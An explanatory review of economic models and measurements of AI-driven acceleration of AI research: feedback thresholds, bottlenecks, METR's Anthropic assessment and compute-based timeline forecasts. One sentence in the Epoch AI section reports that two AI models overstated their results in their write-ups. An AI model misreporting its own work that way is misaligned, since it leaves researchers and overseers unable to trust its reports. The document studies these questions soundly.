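*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives the threshold with fewer assumptions about formulas. It represents AI research as a diagram in which an arrow from one quantity to another means the first helps produce the second. The strength of each arrow is an elasticity. A change passes through the arrows of a loop one after another, so the strength of the loop is the product of its elasticities. If a one percent improvement in algorithms makes AI systems 0.5 percent more capable, and a one percent gain in capability speeds up the discovery of new improvements by 1.2 percent, the loop has a strength of 0.6.

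Their baseline diagram has two loops. One runs directly from the existing stock of algorithms to the discovery of new ones, since past discoveries can help or hinder future ones. The other, which they call the core feedback loop, runs through AI capabilities. Progress accelerates if the strengths of the two loops add up to more than one. If the direct loop has a strength of 0.3 and the core loop 0.6, the total is 0.9 and growth fades. If the second arrow of the core loop strengthens from 1.2 to 1.6, the core loop rises to 0.8, the total becomes 1.1, and growth accelerates. The threshold is one because the growth rate rises only if the rate of discovery increases by a larger percentage than the stock of algorithms.

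In Jones's equation, the direct loop has a strength of 1 − β and the loop through AI researchers has a strength of λη. Their sum exceeds one exactly when the ratio r = λη/β does, but the sum and the ratio are different numbers, and papers use the letter r for both. With λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and η = 1, the ratio is 1.2 and the sum is 1.1.

The diagrams also work when elasticities change over time, as they probably do. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI system that can improve only some of the algorithms that matter. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can speed up only the second. Making the second process ten times more efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, and another tenfold improvement cuts it to 50.5, but the total can never fall below 50. So the loop may start well above break-even and still produce only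 what the paper calls a growth spurt. Some algorithms also have natural ceilings. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast.

Acceleration can also stay confined to a few skills. The core loop depends only on abilities that help improve algorithms, and many of these involve tasks whose answers are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues separate these narrow capabilities from the broad ones that affect the wider economy, and show that the narrow ones can accelerate while the broad ones do not. An argument that goes from faster AI research to AI that outperforms people at everything therefore needs an extra step, showing that gains in narrow skills lead to gains in broad ones.

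Other loops make acceleration easier. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds two: advances in one research sector help the others, and higher economic output funds more research. In the paper's model, growth becomes explosive if all the loops together overcome diminishing returns, which can happen even if the software loop alone would fade. Loops that pass through the whole economy are slower, though. A review by Trammell and Korinek concludes that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not produce one on its own. They find that automating all production, which would let machines build more machines, robustly raises growth a great deal.

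### Weak links

So far AI has done all the research. If people still have to do part of it, a great deal depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input or task can replace another. Suppose research consists of two equally important tasks, and AI does only the first. With σ = 0.5, the formula that economists usually use becomes

research output = 2 ÷ (1/x + 1/y)

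where x is AI output on the first task and y is human output on the second. As x grows without limit, 1/x vanishes and research output approaches 2y. The table keeps y at 1 and compares this case with one where the tasks replace each other easily.

| AI output on the first task | Research output, σ = 0.5 | Research output, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | just under 2 | 266 |
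| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited |

For any σ below one, total output stays finite even if output on some tasks is unlimited, because the slow tasks limit the total. The exact value of σ affects only how high that limit is. People who expect bottlenecks to restrain AI progress therefore have a sound argument, provided that research tasks are hard to substitute for one another and that AI still can't do some of them.

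The ceiling moves, however. When AI takes over a task, the people who used to do it can help with the tasks that remain. Tadepalli works out how much research effort is possible if AI labor is unlimited and people concentrate on what only they can do:

ceiling on research effort = L · (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here L is the number of human researchers and α is the share of tasks AI can perform. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling is 4L when AI can perform half the tasks, 100L at 90 percent and 10,000L at 99 percent. This weakens the objection that people will always be needed for something. The need for people implies a ceiling at every moment, but progress can keep accelerating if that ceiling rises fast enough. Whether it does is another threshold question.

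### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli's model answers that question by separating two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research output a unit of computing power yields on tasks AI can already do, and it grows as A^η, as before. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. For each one percent rise in A, the share that only people can do shrinks by μ percent. A software intelligence explosion then requires both

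λη > β (efficiency)

λμ > (1 − σ)β (capability)

The first condition is the same as r > 1. The second is that the ceiling set by human work rises quickly enough, and it gets harder to meet as σ falls. In the long run, research effort grows only as fast as the slower of the two allows.

In an invented example, λ = 0.5, β = 0.4, σ = 0.5, η = 1 and μ = 0.3. The efficiency condition holds, since 0.5 is more than 0.4, but the capability condition fails, since 0.15 is less than 0.2. Doubling η does not help, because AI finishes its own tasks faster but the tasks left to people still limit overall progress. Growth may accelerate for a while, but it eventually slows. If μ rises to 0.5, both conditions hold.

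Capability can't make up for a lack of efficiency gains either, but for a different reason. A company might have 100 human researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 900 more. If its AI learns to do additional kinds of work, the company can allocate those 900 better across tasks, but it never has more than the equivalent of 1,000 researchers. With a fixed workforce and ideas that keep getting harder to find, growth slows. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because both add researchers.

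The older one-number approach misses this because it treats quantity of work as a substitute for quality. Tadepalli objects that it implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The new model removes that implication for research as a whole but keeps it within each task, where better work counts as more work. It therefore leaves out the possibility of an explosion driven by AI with better judgment than any human researcher. It also leaves out the chips that companies need for experiments, which Tadepalli considers one of the biggest potential bottlenecks, and it never reaches full automation.

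### Delays and other equations

If a break-even value appeared only in models derived from Jones's equation, it might be an artifact of that equation. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a different equation, in which an improvement makes research more productive only after a delay, once it is part of a finished successor system. This model also has a ratio that must exceed one. The ratio is the gain in research productivity that survives the development process, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder.

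Burtsev's number does not depend on the initial speed of research. More chips or staff can speed up progress without bringing it closer to self-amplification, and a loop that has just crossed the threshold can look like ordinary progress. A steep rise in AI performance is therefore poor evidence for or against self-amplification. Amplification can also be temporary, because the number falls below one again once a line of research runs out of easier ideas.

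The length of a development cycle limits how fast the effect of an improvement can grow, much as delayed neutrons limited how fast the chain reaction could grow in Fermi's reactor. If Burtsev's number is 1.2, the effect of a small extra improvement takes at least 3.8 cycles to double, however fast research goes within each cycle. With six-month cycles, that is at least 1.9 years.

Several laboratories can also cross the threshold together when none would cross it alone. Suppose two laboratories each have a loop of strength 0.6, and improvements at either one add 0.5 at the other through published papers, shared tools and staff who change jobs. The combined strength is 1.1, but a regulator who measured each laboratory separately would conclude that both were below the threshold.

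When r is above one, A becomes infinite at a definite date under the power-law equation (Ord, 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). In the earlier table, with r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen, and holds that the model must stop applying before that date. The infinity also depends on the choice of equation. If dA/dt equals A · log A, A eventually outgrows every exponential but stays finite at every date.

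If each generation of AI takes some minimum time to build, A cannot become infinite by any given date, because only a finite number of generations fit into any period and each brings a finite improvement. At r = 1.2 the 31st doubling would take less than six days, and a company that needed weeks to train a new system would fall behind that schedule well before then. "Progress will keep speeding up" is therefore a more robust conclusion than "progress will become infinite by a certain year", even among people who agree that r is above one.

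### What the models have in common

These models all assume that research effort drives progress, that AI adds to research effort, and that ideas get harder to find. All except Burtsev's also belong to the same family of growth equations. A break-even value of one follows from the shared assumptions under many different formulas, with or without delays, and for one laboratory or several. As with Levins's models of species, agreement alone can't show that the assumptions are true, and these models are not independent. Halperin helped to write both the diagram paper and the paper on economic loops, and Tom Davidson, who is first author on the second of these, also contributed to the article by Chan and colleagues.

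Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, identifies an assumption that the standard models share. In Jones's equation, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. Better tools for dividing and coordinating work raise the number of researchers a project can use at once, but developing those tools also takes research.

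This limit creates three cases. If the tools improve at least as quickly as research effort grows, the usual threshold applies. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without causing lasting acceleration. In Trammell's model, an r below one still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an r above one no longer guarantees one.

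The shared assumptions may also understate what AI could do. Ord notes that models in which A measures efficiency describe a "labour explosion", in which the AI researchers become more numerous but no smarter, and suggests treating them as something of a lower bound. Trammell adds that AI systems might develop better research judgment, or come to think in more varied ways than a human team. They are currently much less varied, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. If smarter systems or growing investment in chips can drive acceleration, r > 1 is not strictly necessary for it. Nor is r > 1 sufficient, because of weak links and limits on parallel work. The condition marks the break-even point for one loop, in which better software yields more AI researchers on the same chips.

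Researchers can test the assumption about parallel work without waiting for a takeoff. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed length of time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. The results would show the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and how far better coordination tools can raise it.

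## What measurements say about how fast a takeoff would be

If AI takes over AI research completely, progress will speed up when r, the returns to research effort, is above one, and slow down when it is below one. Nobody has observed fully automated research, so economists estimate r from years in which people did nearly all the work. Others have tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, how quickly AI is taking over research tasks, and how much it has already sped up the companies that build it. Many of these estimates are so close to the threshold between speeding up and slowing down that a defensible change of method moves them across it.

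### Estimating r from past research

The simplest method compares two growth rates. If software A has improved at a steady rate while research effort R was growing, the gain from extra research in Jones's equation must have cancelled out the growing difficulty of new ideas:

λ × growth rate of R = β × growth rate of A

If one percent better software does the work of one percent more researchers, r equals λ/β, so

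r = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of R.

For example, if the computing power needed for some result halves every year while the research workforce doubles every 15 months, r is 1.25.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for three subfields of AI, using the number of different people publishing papers in each as a proxy for research effort. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues report 90 percent intervals of 0.38 to 2.71, 0.73 to 2.09 and 1.07 to 3.21 for these estimates. Only the last interval, for language models, is entirely above one.

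Tadepalli compares these with other published figures. Erdil and colleagues (2024) used data on computer chess, and Davidson and Houlden (2025) used data on computer vision. Eth and Davidson (2025) gave a range with no central estimate.

| Estimate | Data | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
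| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | None | 1–4 |

Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's results to estimate how fast a takeoff would be. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. They assumed that the first doubling of software quality after full automation would take 4.5 months, in line with recent progress. Each later doubling would then take 76 percent as long as the one before, and after about a year and a half progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

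The next table keeps their β and their first doubling, and changes only r.

| r | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | Never, because progress slows down |
| 1.05 | 9.8 years |
| 1.2 | 2.6 years |
| 1.39 | 1.4 years |
| 1.9 | 9 months |

All of these values lie inside the interval for computer vision. Even an exact value of r would not determine the takeoff speed, which also depends on λ and β separately. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, whereas most models in this field cap λ at one. With λ at one and r still at 1.39, the tenfold speedup takes 23 months instead of 17.

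A more serious problem with the data is that computing power grew enormously over the same years. Chan and colleagues warn that some of the progress credited to better software may have depended on that growth, which would make r too high for a period in which the stock of chips stays fixed. This bias could be large. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whose *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* is one of Tadepalli's sources, retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but innovations that help mainly at large scale contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving a gain of only about 2.6-fold that does not depend on scale.

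Other gaps could make the published values too low. Most estimates leave out better tools for the model and improvements made after its main training run. The estimates also measure how much compute companies need to train a model, but the number of AI researchers they can run depends on how much compute a trained model needs. Counting published authors could bias r in either direction, since a narrow definition of a subfield misses contributors from neighboring fields.

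These studies therefore don't show that r is above one, nor does the growing difficulty of finding new ideas show that it is below one. Researchers have, however, ruled out the strongest forms of the arguments for and against takeoff. If past research had shown returns near 0.1, which was possible, diminishing returns would have been a nearly decisive objection to takeoff.

### Researchers and chips

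An AI company that automates research can multiply its researchers much faster than its chips. Whether a shortage of chips then slows its research depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between research labor and the computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu were the first to try to measure it, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, taking wages from financial statements where available and otherwise from job postings and salary websites.

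Computing power became much cheaper over those years relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using far more of it per researcher, that suggests one can replace the other. Whitfill and Wu's first model is

ln(computing power per researcher) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of computing power).

The first model gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so chips and researchers are strong substitutes. The second model replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest AI models. As those AI models grow, each experiment requires more chips. On the same 27 observations, the second model gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, additional researchers achieve nothing unless the number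 of experiments grows too.

The same data can support both answers. Suppose computing power becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages, companies use 100 times as much of it per researcher, and the largest training runs also become 100 times bigger. If we count raw computing power, use per researcher rose 100-fold as the relative price fell tenfold, so σ is 2. If we count frontier experiments instead, each one became 10 times more expensive relative to wages because it needs 100 times the computing power, but companies ran as many per researcher as before, so σ is 0.

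The choice determines whether an explosion is plausible. With σ above one, an explosion requires the usual condition, that r exceeds one. With σ below one, a fixed stock of chips limits research however many AI researchers there are. Progress could accelerate only if each discovery made the next one so much easier that a fixed human staff would have made accelerating progress without any AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible. Better algorithms don't remove the limit in the second model, because they reduce the compute needed for an experiment and for a frontier model by the same proportion, leaving the number of frontier experiments unchanged.

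Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two models. They point out that if the first were correct, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not have changed σ. The first model's result is also less secure because σ falls to 0.89 when computing power is priced another way. The second model has a worse data problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing and set it at a third of training computing for every company in every year. This assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if it did.

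If useful experiments must grow in step with the largest models, more AI researchers alone won't sustain acceleration. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence for that condition as mixed. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, but small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, a fixed skill at extrapolating from small experiments makes no difference, but AI that kept getting better at extrapolating would, because the same chips would then yield more and more useful experiments.

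Better data would help more here than another regression. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams random amounts of AI labor and computing power and compare the results. It would be much cheaper to ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would barely help but doubling both would help a lot, researchers and computing power are complements.

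No one has estimated the other σ that matters, the one between the research tasks AI can do and those it can't. Modelers have set it at 0.5, 0.61 or 0.67, using evidence about how well machines replace workers in the economy generally. Skeptics who expect the tasks AI can't do to slow AI research therefore have no measurement of how much they would slow it.

### Tadepalli's simulation

Tadepalli's two conditions are that AI improves fast enough in efficiency and that it improves fast enough in capability, meaning the share of research tasks it can do. To calibrate the model, he expressed each condition as a return that must exceed one.

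For efficiency, he estimated that the computing power needed for a fixed task falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year, while the staff of leading AI companies grows by a factor of about 2.4. In logarithms, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so the efficiency returns are 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli used the time horizon measured by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. An AI's time horizon is the number of hours a skilled person would need for tasks that the AI completes half the time. On METR's tasks, it has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumed that an AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones, and estimated how research work is spread over short and long tasks. On those assumptions, each doubling of the horizon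 automates about 60 percent of the work left to people. He attributed 46 percent of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to more computing power. With σ between tasks at 0.61, the capability returns are 3.45.

At these central values both conditions hold. Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing the inputs from ranges that span the published evidence. The 95 percent intervals were 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. The median capability return was only 2.01, mainly because the ranges for σ and for the spread of task lengths extend further below the central values than above them. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the simulations, only the capability condition in 37 percent, only the efficiency condition in 7 percent, and neither in 7 percent.

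Tadepalli says the 49 percent figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. It depends on how wide he made each range.

The estimate also changes easily. Its figure for efficiency progress pools four studies, with half the weight on one that inferred progress from the falling price of running AI models. Dividing each study's figure by the same growth in staff gives efficiency returns of 1.36, 1.15, 1.07 and 0.10. The lowest comes from the scale-independent gain in the study by Gundlach and colleagues. Two defensible choices move the pooled returns of 1.07 in opposite directions. Dropping that study and reweighting the rest raises them to 1.26, while keeping it but counting computing power for experiments as a research input alongside staff lowers them to 0.80.

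The ranking of the two returns is more robust. Efficiency had the lower return, and so was the tighter limit, in 80 percent of the simulations. One reason is that both returns are divided by the growth of research staff, so an error in that number can't change which is larger. At the central values, efficiency progress would have to be 3.2 times as fast for capability to become the bottleneck.

The ranking is also uncertain because Tadepalli estimated how work is distributed among long tasks from only 15 tasks in METR's set, those that took people more than four hours and had measured times. Fitting the same curve to all tasks above one hour cuts the capability returns from 3.45 to 1.37. Setting σ to zero instead, so that tasks can't replace each other at all, cuts them to 1.35. Either change alone leaves efficiency as the tighter limit, but together they reduce the capability returns to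 0.54 and reverse the ranking.

The ranking suggests that regulators should watch efficiency gains, because slowing them enough would rule out an explosion in this model however fast AI learned new tasks. The amount of slowing needed is again uncertain, ranging from a 6 percent cut in the efficiency returns at the central value to a 60 percent cut at the top of the interval.

The simulations also show that the rate of efficiency progress is the input most worth measuring more accurately. Learning its true value would remove 45 percent of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, while learning all five other inputs together would remove 24 percent. The rest depends on how the inputs combine. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

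### How strong the loop is now

People still do part of AI research, so r does not describe the present. Cunningham and colleagues instead asked whether today's feedback loop is strong enough to sustain acceleration. They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. One point is roughly the gap between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

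Their condition multiplies three numbers:

returns to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

They set the returns to research at 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had been growing about threefold a year. Data on past models suggest that each log unit of algorithmic progress corresponds to 6.5 index points. The loop therefore sustains itself if one more index point raises research productivity by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent.

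Cunningham and colleagues had little evidence about the actual productivity gain per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's technical staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

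The estimated gain of 9 percent a point is well below the 15 percent threshold, a rate that would have made researchers more than nine times as productive by now. If their productivity has only doubled, the estimate drops to 4 percent. But the threshold depends on the returns to research. At Ho and Whitfill's figure of 1.89 for language models, the threshold falls to 8 percent, and a gain of 9 percent would exceed it. Returns of about 1.8 are enough for a 9 percent gain to reach the threshold.

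The gain per point may also have risen recently, which the average would not show. If the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last 4 doubled it again, the average would still be 9 percent per point, but the last 4 would each have added 19 percent. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be increasing, and pointed to OpenAI's report in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Such a jump also undermines the assumption of steady growth that they used to estimate the returns to research.

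The conclusion that AI's contribution is growing holds under all these changes. The loop was probably still below the threshold during the period studied, but a policy that depends on it staying there would need new measurements every few months.

### From AI research to the whole economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, applied the idea of weak links to economic growth. Growth accelerates in both of their calibrations. In one it reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, a change most people would hardly notice, and in the other it becomes infinite around 2060. The model must stop applying by the time growth becomes infinite, but the two results are still very different. A report of only one calibration would seem to either refute or confirm fears of an explosion, depending on which one it used.

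One objection to the slow calibration is that AI may take over tasks much faster than machines did in the past. Tadepalli's central values imply that better software alone eliminates about two thirds of the remaining human-only work in AI research each year. But AI research is unusually easy to automate, because it takes place on computers and often has clear measures of success. METR's tasks are also tidier than real work, so that rate is a poor guide to automation in hospitals or on building sites.

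AI could be dangerous even if economic growth is slow. Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI more than its harms. A benefit usually requires every step in a chain to work, so the slowest step holds it up, whereas an attacker may need to get only one thing right. In an example from Chan and colleagues, AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and inject it one person at a time. A forecast of modest economic growth is therefore weak evidence about how much time society has to prepare for AI's dangers.

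### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from inside one company, Anthropic. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked there from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results. METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of its models.

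METR measured progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty within one method of analysis. Other reasonable analysis choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

METR offered two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the starting point wrong and 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than its competitors do, so that comparing it with them understates its progress and makes 1.4 too low. Overall, METR judged that the pace had roughly doubled, but that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

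METR also guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the contributions to the extra speed simply add up, the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one without AI, and AI raised it to 1.9. If the true total is 1.4, AI added only about 0.3 at the same share. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computing did not explain the acceleration, but thought other causes mattered more in late 2025. Ruling out training computing removes one rival explanation but doesn't confirm the 80 percent estimate, which METR called substantially uncertain.

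Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and describe what kinds of evidence were missing, but it noted that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment about how to interpret it.

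In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The measurements are so imprecise that a company and its reviewer can look at the same private data and disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed.

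Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, used the findings to argue that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away. Mowshowitz acknowledged that the estimates might be wrong, but emphasized that METR had found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. The AI Futures Project also relied on METR's figure when it shortened its forecasts.

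A doubled pace does not show that the loop is self-sustaining. In the earlier example of two equally important tasks with σ = 0.5, AI could never more than double the pace while people still do one of the tasks. An explosion would also pass through a doubled pace. Telling these cases apart would require seeing whether the next equal improvement in AI produces a larger or smaller gain in speed. Only the direction of METR's finding holds under all its alternative choices. Capability scores rose faster than before in every case, though only a tenth faster in the lowest.

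### Evidence from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup in its own AI progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and investment. A human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes.

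Anthropic had reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Part of the contrast between the companies may therefore be real, but they also define and measure these things differently, and METR examined Anthropic from outside while DeepMind assessed itself. Either way, the share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to the speed of research. If writing code was never the slowest step, doing it faster does little to speed up the research as a whole.

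DeepMind's position became less clear after an interview published at the end of November, in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International (2026). He may have been describing a change since the October data, or using the term more loosely, since AI can contribute a good deal to each new model without raising the trend. A measured index deserves more weight than an interview, but this one, which had shown no change by October, can't rule out a change in November.

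In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found and the models had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence that AI can invent methods. In an earlier study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents do all the engineering on two unpublished research questions. The researchers who had worked on those questions rejected both results.

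One invention and two research questions make a small sample, and the models are already out of date. The failures are compatible with METR's result, which concerns well-specified tasks. AI can save researchers a great deal of time on well-defined work while contributing little to finding a new method. If that remains true, invention will limit the pace of research, and further gains in coding will speed it up less and less. Repeating Epoch AI's test on each new generation of models, always with a method they have not seen, would show whether AI is getting better at invention.

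## Forecasts based on computing power

Estimates of how fast a takeoff would be don't say when it would start. To put a date on advanced AI, forecasters have mostly relied on computing power, because larger training runs have kept producing more capable AI and because purchases of chips leave a public record. The method needs these inputs:

- the computing power it would take to train the AI in question with today's methods
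- the computing power a leading developer can afford for one training run today
- the yearly growth in spending, in computing power per dollar, and in the efficiency of algorithms

Multiplying the three growth rates gives the growth of effective compute. If spending doubles in a year, a dollar buys 25 percent more computing, and better algorithms get 60 percent more out of it, effective compute grows fourfold (2 × 1.25 × 1.6). The wait is then

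years = gap in orders of magnitude ÷ yearly growth in orders of magnitude.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so tenfold growth counts as 1 a year and fourfold growth as 0.6.

| Gap to close | 2.5-fold yearly growth | Fourfold | Tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 orders of magnitude | 7.5 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| 6 orders of magnitude | 15 years | 10 years | 6 years |
| 12 orders of magnitude | 30 years | 20 years | 12 years |

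If computing power grows fourfold each year, a guess at the requirement that is ten times too low makes the forecast 1.7 years too early, however large the gap between current and required computing power. A mistake about the growth rate lengthens or shortens the whole wait, so it shifts the date more when that gap is large.

### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind is by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), she estimated when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. She measured computing in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of the time, had taken about 10²³ FLOP.

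Nobody knew how many FLOP transformative AI would take, so Cotra looked for biological comparisons, which she called anchors. She put most of her weight on a neural network about as powerful as a human brain. She estimated the brain's computation at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and multiplied that by ten because human designs are probably less efficient. She then used the proportions of existing networks to estimate how many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) such a network would have and how much data it would need.

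The forecast also depends on how long the AI must act before its performance can be measured, which Cotra called the effective horizon. A next-word prediction can be scored at once, while a research plan might take months to evaluate. Each second of horizon adds roughly 10³⁰ FLOP to the computation needed for training. Cotra found every horizon from one second to several years plausible, and called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

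| Anchor | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime of brain activity, adjusted upward | 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Network with as few parameters as the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of hours to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of weeks to years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| All animal brains over the course of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
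| None of these is enough | | 10% |

The evolution estimate shows how rough the inputs are. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor had a nervous system like a tiny worm's, running at 10,000 FLOP per second, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, that comes to about 10⁴¹ FLOP. She wrote that she had spent the least time on this anchor.

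Cotra combined the anchors with growth rates that level off in the long run. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, this gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. In the AXRP interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she said the estimated requirement spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. Fourfold yearly growth would take about 37 years to cover that range.

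### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, answered with an older forecast. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a human brain performs 10 trillion operations per second, and predicted that supercomputers would match it by about 2010 and make human-level AI possible. Such supercomputers existed by 2008, but nobody had built human-level AI by 2010.

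Yudkowsky argued that the date depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing they need at a given level of knowledge. He said that only the first can be graphed neatly, and that ignorance of either of the others is enough to ruin the forecast. He compared the anchors to a forecast based on electricity use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy so differently. He argued that they use computation just as differently, and that averaging several such estimates makes the method look careful without fixing it.

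Yudkowsky wrote the essay as a dialogue in which his opponents made a good argument. They said that researchers may find a route that needs less computing power than the one Cotra described, but if her route would work, the amount it needs is still an upper bound. Yudkowsky responded that it might not work at all. He suspected that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. His opponents then objected that he could hardly call the estimate both useless as a bound and predictably too late. He granted "some justice" to this. He held that the anchors gave very little information about timing, and he separately expected AI sooner than 2050 for other reasons.

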